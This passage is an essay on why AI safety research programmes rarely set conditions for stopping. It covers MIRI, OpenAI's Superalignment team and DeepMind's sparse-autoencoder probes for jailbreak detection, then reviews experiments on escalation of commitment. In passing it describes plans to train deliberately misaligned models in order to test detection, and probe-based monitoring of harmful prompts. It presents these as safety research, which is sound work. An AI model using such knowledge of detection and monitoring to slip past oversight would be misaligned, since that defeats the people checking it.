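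Part of the reason was that MIRI believed other organisations might build dangerously capable AI before long, and an alignment method that came later would be worth very little. In the rule p × V > C, p is therefore the chance of succeeding in time. If a programme has a 60% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 10% chance of succeeding in time, p is 10%. Slow progress can then be enough reason to stop, even if the theory is right.

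Lack of money does not explain the decision. Donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, and it held no formal winter fundraiser. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the programme even though they had supplied some of its founding ideas, which made them the people most likely to escalate their commitment. Some of their staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new approaches.

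Years later, an employee commented on a MIRI fundraising post that a failed research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021 but seems to have meant the same programme. Both judgements may be correct, since a good bet can lose, but outsiders can't check either without seeing the research.

### From research to persuasion

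MIRI took about three years to settle on a replacement for the research programme it had dropped. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until it was far better understood.

Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AI of broadly human ability was nine years away. MIRI had also become more hopeful about persuasion. The public had been more receptive than MIRI expected to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium, and senators had invited Bourgon to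 discuss the risk of extinction.

MIRI still thought the new strategy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. An organisation that compares plans this way can drop a programme because an alternative has improved, even if the programme itself has had no disappointing results. A fixed failure condition would not cover that case. The update did not name a result that would make MIRI give up the new strategy either.

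One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI developers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Her published dissent gave readers a competing forecast to compare with what happened later.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI adopted the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of that year, it had set up new teams to pursue this goal and had enough reserves to operate for about two years.

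### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a team and gave it four years to try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

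The bet was that AI could do most of the research. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. To make sure the first one was trustworthy, the team planned to:

- train it with help from other AI systems, which would assess work too difficult for people to judge;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
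- deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

A footnote in the announcement defined success as producing evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. If the team did not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped that the findings would help everyone "plan appropriately". The programme had a target date and a rough test of success, but no earlier milestones at which to reconsider the approach. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to hold back from building superintelligence if the team failed. The company's safety framework, which dealt with halting development, came out later that year.

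OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months into a planned four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and the company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

#### What happened to the 20%

Six people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to *Fortune*'s requests for comment.

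*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware. That figure is second-hand but fits what *Fortune*'s sources described.

OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. One source said the team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. If OpenAI had started with 100 units of computing power and doubled its total every year, five units a year would have fallen from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise on the 5% reading while giving the team a tiny share of its computing power. If most of the computing power was due at the end, no one could have proved a breach before 2027.

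Pressure on employees also made a breach harder to detect. Staff who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that meant they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that he would fix it. *Fortune*'s sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. The public learned about the missing computing power only after the team no longer existed.

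#### Why the team ended

The team's methods had not clearly failed, and accounts of its difficulties describe a lack of support rather than a scientific result. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. Kahn's source said that a shortage of computing power prevented more ambitious work, and Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Five sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and staff forced Altman's return. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

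There may also have been a disagreement about methods. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models already under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI also moved the researchers into its wider research division, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

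Spreading safety researchers among the people who build models can help them test ideas on the newest systems. It also makes safety work harder to measure, because outsiders can no longer ask about a separate team's budget. If OpenAI had evidence that the original approach was failing, it could have published it. Without that evidence, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the end of the team about whether automated alignment research works.

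### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model seems to spread each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained to approximate the activations as a combination of a few "latents" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one understandable concept, such as a question or a threat.

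Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released a large set of them, Gemma Scope, for other researchers. The team then tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a useful task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever to achieve the field's ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

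The task was to detect users who wanted help doing harm, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team compared this with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a rule based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidents in the training examples.

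The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then checked them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from different datasets, which included jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to list synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The SAE probes did worse:

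- A probe with a single latent could not even fit the training examples properly.
- Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also seemed to discard relevant information. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt from the original SAEs scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the real activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

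The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Through an SAE latent for question marks, the team had discovered that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harmful intent. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe too.

#### The decision and the replies

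Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept the method as a tool. They considered their own result disheartening but not decisive. Other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared probes across many datasets and found that SAEs rarely had an advantage. Researchers had also got disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or to remove information from them.

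The team nearly had a failure condition, since it decided that SAEs should at least approach the simple method's performance on a real task. But it described this standard when it published the results, and it didn't say how close would be enough. After the extra training, the best single latent came close to the linear probe in some cases, so the team might have reached a different verdict with a lenient threshold.

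Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data, because the idea that probes benefit from using only a few concepts is a separate hypothesis. Marks thought the results should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general more than of SAEs. Another reader pointed out that a linear probe is designed to find a concept people have already defined, while an SAE is meant to discover the concepts a model uses.

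These objections are strong against treating the probe test as decisive, but weaker against the decision itself, which rested on several failed applications and known technical flaws. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Marks accepted that anyone who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking had reason to change their mind.

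Some researchers continued working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for reasons the tests could not rule out. The group that ran the parallel study considered it reasonable, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, to pursue a better kind of SAE if someone had a promising idea. The blogger agarriga argued in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs were the best attempt so far to separate a model's concepts, even though they had not helped in the blogger's own research.

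#### Where the method stands in 2026

Google DeepMind soon made another large investment in SAEs. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covered every size of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters and required about 110 petabytes of stored data. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

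This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the March decision concerned research on improving the method. The team had said it might return to that research if someone made significant progress on the main flaws, and had already named Matryoshka SAEs, which the new release used, as an encouraging technique. But "significant progress" is vague enough that the team could have defended either choice.

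Evidence of the method's limits has also grown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, compared SAEs trained on real language models with SAEs trained on networks with random weights. In many settings both got similar scores on the usual quality measures, so a good score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

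Researchers still build and use SAEs. In 2026 the interpretability site Neuronpedia listed sets of SAEs for newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and one of the sets was released by the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers now use SAEs mainly to explore models and suggest hypotheses, a much smaller role than the method's supporters had hoped for.

### Why agendas rarely name a fatal result

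To tell why a programme stopped, it helps to ask whether more money or computing power would have kept it going. At MIRI it probably would not have, and DeepMind still had the resources to produce a huge new set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after cutting back its research on them. Superalignment's researchers, by contrast, had asked for more computing power and wanted to continue. If the programmes had published failure conditions, outsiders could have checked whether those conditions had been met, which would have helped them tell these cases apart.

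Researchers have understandable reasons for not setting an abandonment condition. In exploratory work, they often can't tell a bad idea from a good idea carried out badly, as Soares found at MIRI. Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the fundamental flaws of sparse autoencoders from fixable ones. Organisations also use research agendas to recruit. MIRI, in its 2018 update, and OpenAI, in its Superalignment announcement, both asked readers to apply for jobs, and few organisations would want to tell applicants what might end the project they were joining.

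A programme can also continue because its usual measures of progress keep improving. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had made "significant tactical errors" by spending 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations with few latents. The scores got better, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful, so no score could have shown that the method was failing.

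The same post does include a rule for when to stop. The team aims to limit exploratory projects to two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards a longer-term safety goal. If they can't find one, they move on to another approach or project. The rule has a deadline, a trigger and a required action, which is more than MIRI or OpenAI published. But the researchers judge for themselves whether a task is good enough, and the rule ends projects of a few weeks rather than programmes of several years.

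A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that its approach steers people away from the most important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. The first reader is right that a strict test of usefulness could end deep research too early, but a failure condition can measure something else, such as progress in understanding, which was the subject of Garrabrant's yearly predictions at MIRI.

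Outsiders can also write predictions. A critic assigned probabilities to things that Anthropic's next major sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper might achieve, and graded the paper in *EIS XIII* after it appeared in May 2024. For each achievement given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it included the achievement and lost p points if it did not. It scored −0.74, whereas accurate probabilities would give an average score of zero. One paper's score is too little evidence to end a research programme, and the critic chose the list, but a funder could agree on such a list with the researchers beforehand and make the next large grant depend on the score.

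For SAEs, the list might have included scoring within 0.01 of a linear probe on several tasks and clearly outscoring SAEs trained on random networks. Marks's objection shows why supporters of a method should help choose the tasks. If they agree in advance that a test is fair, it will be harder for them to dismiss a bad result, or for critics to exaggerate a failure at something the method was never meant to do.

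## Experiments on stopping rules set in advance

Real cases rarely show why an organisation stopped, because several things change at once. Pfizer had an independent committee for torcetrapib, for example, but the company also had little left to gain from the drug. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same failing project, give only one group a stopping rule, and compare how many people in each group stop.

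### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw published the founding experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. Business students played an executive dividing research money between a company's two divisions. Some chose which division got the first round of funding, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When that division did badly, the students who had picked it gave it more of the next round than the others did. Staw thought they were trying to justify their first choice.

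The result has not held up well in replication. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects, as a sensible investor would. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a record of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result, from a 2022 study of what happens when responsibility passes to someone else. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

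These results are less favourable to Staw than the main meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), which concluded that self-justification was a powerful cause of escalation. However, the combined effect in the meta-analysis would look too large if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. Responsibility for the first decision probably does matter in some settings, but it may not be the main problem for an abandonment condition to fix.

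### Comparing the remedies

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, compared remedies directly. Their participants were senior executives, who had to decide whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five aids meant to reduce that bias, with these results:

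| Remedy | Effect on commitment to the failing product |
|---|---|
| Better information | Little reduction |
| A rule the manager wrote at launch | Little reduction |
| A rule already written for the manager, accepted at launch | Among the largest reductions |
| A new person to make the stop decision | Marginally larger still |

None of the aids removed the bias completely.

The difference between the two kinds of rule matters most for abandonment conditions. In both cases the manager committed to a rule before seeing any results, but the commitment helped much more when someone else had written the rule. A self-written rule can fail because the manager sets an undemanding limit or because the manager ignores a good one. The ranking does not distinguish between these failures, which need different solutions. An outsider who reviews the limit at the start can correct an undemanding one, but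 only someone with power over the later decision can make the manager keep to the limit.

AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, which is the weaker kind of rule. Drug trials with independent committees combine the two stronger remedies.

The executives in this experiment tended to continue even when the evidence against their product was clearer. This is relevant to AI safety frameworks because much of the effort in them goes into more accurate tests.

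An earlier comparison produced results more favourable to rules. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw tested several remedies, including minimum targets that a project had to reach. They found that targets helped and that reducing people's need to justify themselves was very effective. The failed replications of Staw's original experiment give some reason to doubt the second finding.

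### Two-thirds went on after missing the minimum

*The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) gives the clearest figures on how often people override a rule. Liang adapted the case used by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin and gave it to business master's students, who were aged 27 or 28 on average and had several years of work experience.

The case concerns a company that makes emission valves for cars. Half the students played a product manager, decided whether to launch a new valve, and then managed it for two years. The analysis excluded the few who chose not to launch. The other half took over after someone else had launched and managed the valve. Within each half, some students learned that the company required a market share of at least 25%, and the rest got the same information without that minimum. The valve's share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two.

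A second version used a much weaker product. The minimum was 10%, and the instructions added that the company should otherwise terminate the project. The valve's share fell from 11% to 9.5%. In both versions, then, the product missed the minimum by a twentieth and was still losing ground. The table shows the percentage of students who chose to continue:

| Who decided | 25% version, no minimum | 25% version, with minimum | 10% version, no minimum | 10% version, with minimum |
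|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager who launched it | 67% | 77% | 60% | 65% |
| A new person | 35% | 69% | 25% | 56% |

Everyone who had a minimum would have stopped if they had followed it, but 73% continued in the first version and 60% in the second, about two-thirds overall. The clearer instruction to terminate may have helped a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The minimum also made new decision-makers about twice as likely to continue. Without a minimum, they were much more willing to stop than the managers who had launched the valve, as in the 1997 experiment, but setting one removed most of that gap. The minimum had no statistically significant effect on the original managers.

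Liang's explanation is that students treated the minimum as a target. Students without a minimum compared the valve's sales with the company's original hopes, which looked out of reach, while those with one compared 23.75% with the 25% minimum and thought they were nearly there. New decision-makers given a minimum rated the goal's attainability at 5.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.5 for those without one, and considered the results less bad. People try harder as a goal gets closer, so a product just below the minimum can seem to deserve more effort.

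A less psychological explanation is that the students may have used the 25% minimum as information about the product's prospects and overlooked that it was an instruction. Someone who has never run a valve business might reasonably infer from the minimum that the company would be content with 25%, and so find 23.75% only slightly disappointing.

Across both versions, Liang estimated that being responsible for the launch multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.5, and that having a minimum multiplied them by almost as much. The effect of a minimum differed greatly between new and original managers, which the combined estimate does not show. The much weaker product in the second version had no significant effect. The percentages and test statistics for the 10% version fit 94 answers, although 121 students should have remained after the exclusions.

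These results seem to contradict the 1997 finding that a rule written by others works, but the experiments differed in two ways. The executives in the 1997 study committed themselves to the rule at launch, whereas Liang's students only learned that it existed. Liang also tested only near misses. Earlier work cited by Liang found that people with explicit goals put in more when feedback went from mildly to moderately bad, and put in less when it was very bad. A minimum may therefore work well when a project misses it by a wide margin but badly when it misses narrowly, which is when the organisation most needs the rule.

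The torcetrapib committee acted on a result that only just crossed its boundary, so people can keep to a stopping rule even when the margin is narrow. The members knew that crossing the boundary called for a recommendation to stop, and the extra deaths gave them a strong reason to make one. An organisation that expects narrow misses could write down in advance what happens after one, such as a single extension of fixed length followed by automatic termination.

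### Optimism that outlasts the evidence

If a new person is the best remedy, it matters why the original manager doesn't change course. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) considered three possibilities. A manager who made the first decision may see the bad news clearly but refuse to change course, perhaps to avoid losing face. Having made that decision may instead distort how the manager reads the news. Or the manager may have started out optimistic and adjusted too little, which could happen to anyone who believed in the project, whether or not they launched it.

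To tell these apart, the researchers varied how involved managers were in the launch, how promising the product first looked, and how badly it then did. They measured each manager's beliefs before and after the bad news and modelled the change as

new estimate = a × new data + b × old estimate + c × old overall opinion of the project

The first two terms reflect ordinary good reasoning. Someone estimating market share should combine new figures with what they already knew, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The third term should be zero, because a general liking for the project is not evidence about its market share.

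Suppose a manager expected a product to win a 30% market share, the data show 20%, and both numbers are equally reliable. The manager's estimate should fall to 25%. If enthusiasm adds three points, the manager will believe 28%. If the product needs 26% to be worth keeping, the manager will continue, while a neutral colleague who has read the same report will stop.

The researchers found that escalation came mainly from early optimism that managers improperly carried over, whether or not they had been involved in the launch. A company may therefore gain very little by replacing the project's leader with a colleague who has spent two years trusting the same forecasts. Liang's results complicate this account, because newcomers with no earlier opinion of the valve also continued when its share was close to the minimum. People seem to continue when they believe, at the time of the decision, that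 the goal is still within reach, and either an old forecast or a nearby target can create that belief.

Changing the decision-maker can also make the original cost estimates less accurate. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment by Brüggen and Luft in which subordinates knew what their projects would cost and gave predictions to a superior, who chose which to fund. Subordinates understated the cost by an average of 3.66 when the same superior stayed in charge, and by 5.22 when the superior changed. In every round, the understatement was larger with a change of superior. An organisation that promises a new decision-maker at the review stage may therefore approve worse projects, unless somebody also checks the original estimates.

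Two of the researchers behind the 1997 experiment later questioned its best remedy, bringing in a new decision maker. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reported counterintuitive results for projects that work like options, where a company makes a small first investment for the right to decide later whether to make a bigger one. Pharmaceutical research and staged venture funding often have this structure. The case for a new decision maker is therefore strongest for a project that the company approved as a whole and then found to be failing.

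### Limits that people choose for themselves

In *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize-Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad (2022) studied the limits people set when they cannot override them. Participants faced a series of independent lotteries and had to commit in advance to a total gain and a total loss, either of which would end the series.

The choice involves a trade-off that simple arithmetic can show. If each lottery is an even chance of winning or losing 1, the chance of reaching a gain of G before a loss of L is

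L / (G + L)

A player who stops after gaining 10 or losing 30 has a 75% chance of winning 10 and a 25% chance of losing 30. A player who stops after gaining 30 or losing 10 has a 25% chance of winning 30 and a 75% chance of losing 10. Both rules average zero, but the first usually ends in a small gain and occasionally in a large loss.

A small share of participants consistently set the gain bound wider than the loss bound, and a larger share consistently did the reverse. Prominent theories of decision-making could not explain most people's choices. Lotteries are very different from managing a project, but the finding suggests one reason why self-written rules do so little. When asked in advance how much they are prepared to lose, many people set a distant limit because it makes them more likely to finish with a win.

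People can also set limits that are too strict. Chip Heath's 1995 experiments, reported in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, showed that people set a mental budget for a project and tend to stop when they have spent it, even if finishing would be profitable. For example, a person might have spent 95 of a budget of 100 and need another 20 to finish a project certain to be worth 60. Finishing would gain them 40 from that point, but it would bring total spending to 115, so a person who keeps to the budget gives up.

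Heath's result is a reason for caution about any trigger based on total spending, including the cost limits for American weapons programmes, which count money the Pentagon has already spent. Such a trigger can stop an organisation from drifting into growing losses, but it will sometimes end a project that has become cheap to finish. A limit on the remaining cost avoids this mistake, but it depends on estimates that managers can keep setting too low, whereas they cannot easily dispute what they have already spent.

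Several experiments that Liang reviews found that people want to continue a project more as it nears its end, whether or not they are responsible for it. This is partly rational, because a lower chance of success is enough to justify continuing when the remaining cost is lower. It becomes a mistake when people complete something that nobody will want because it is already 90% finished.

### From the laboratory to organisations

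There is much less evidence from the field. The banking study that Kelly and Milkman cite, in which new executives were more likely to retreat from problem loans, is consistent with the experiments on new decision-makers. But new executives also have other reasons to write off bad loans quickly, because the losses will count against a predecessor and make later results look better. Boards may also replace executives because the loans have become impossible to defend. Either explanation would produce the same pattern without any change in how people judge the evidence.

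Stopping rules are hard to study in the field partly because few teams seem to use them. Liang notes that no team in Sarangee and colleagues' (2014) study of product development reported using a stopping rule to prevent escalation. Sarangee and colleagues still recommended that companies cancel projects that fail criteria set at the start.

Sleesman and colleagues found that escalation did not depend on whether the participants were undergraduates, graduate students or working professionals, and the 1997 experiment used senior executives. The experiments usually involve imaginary money, which is a more serious weakness than their choice of participants. In the valve case, nobody would lose a job, a bonus or a team by stopping, or lose savings by continuing.

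Most experiments also cover only one decision, so they cannot show how people respond to a second or third bad report. Real projects have many reviews, and Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, noted that companies often let a new product through them even when it is forecast to do badly.

Managers' past mistakes also matter. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failure and having abandoned a promising project too soon had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment the next time. A company that has just stopped a project by mistake, as Biogen believed it had with aducanumab, may therefore apply the same written rule differently from one that has just wasted money on a failure.

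Competition is the largest difference between the experiments and the situation AI developers face. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that convincing examples of people continuing to spend on failing projects usually come from organisations, and that forces such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. If so, a new decision-maker with no attachment to the project might also continue, because the rival would still be there. The valve company's main competitor appears only as an uncertainty in the forecast, and it gains nothing extra when a student decides to stop. A closer test would give two teams the same failing project and let whichever team continued longer take the other's customers.
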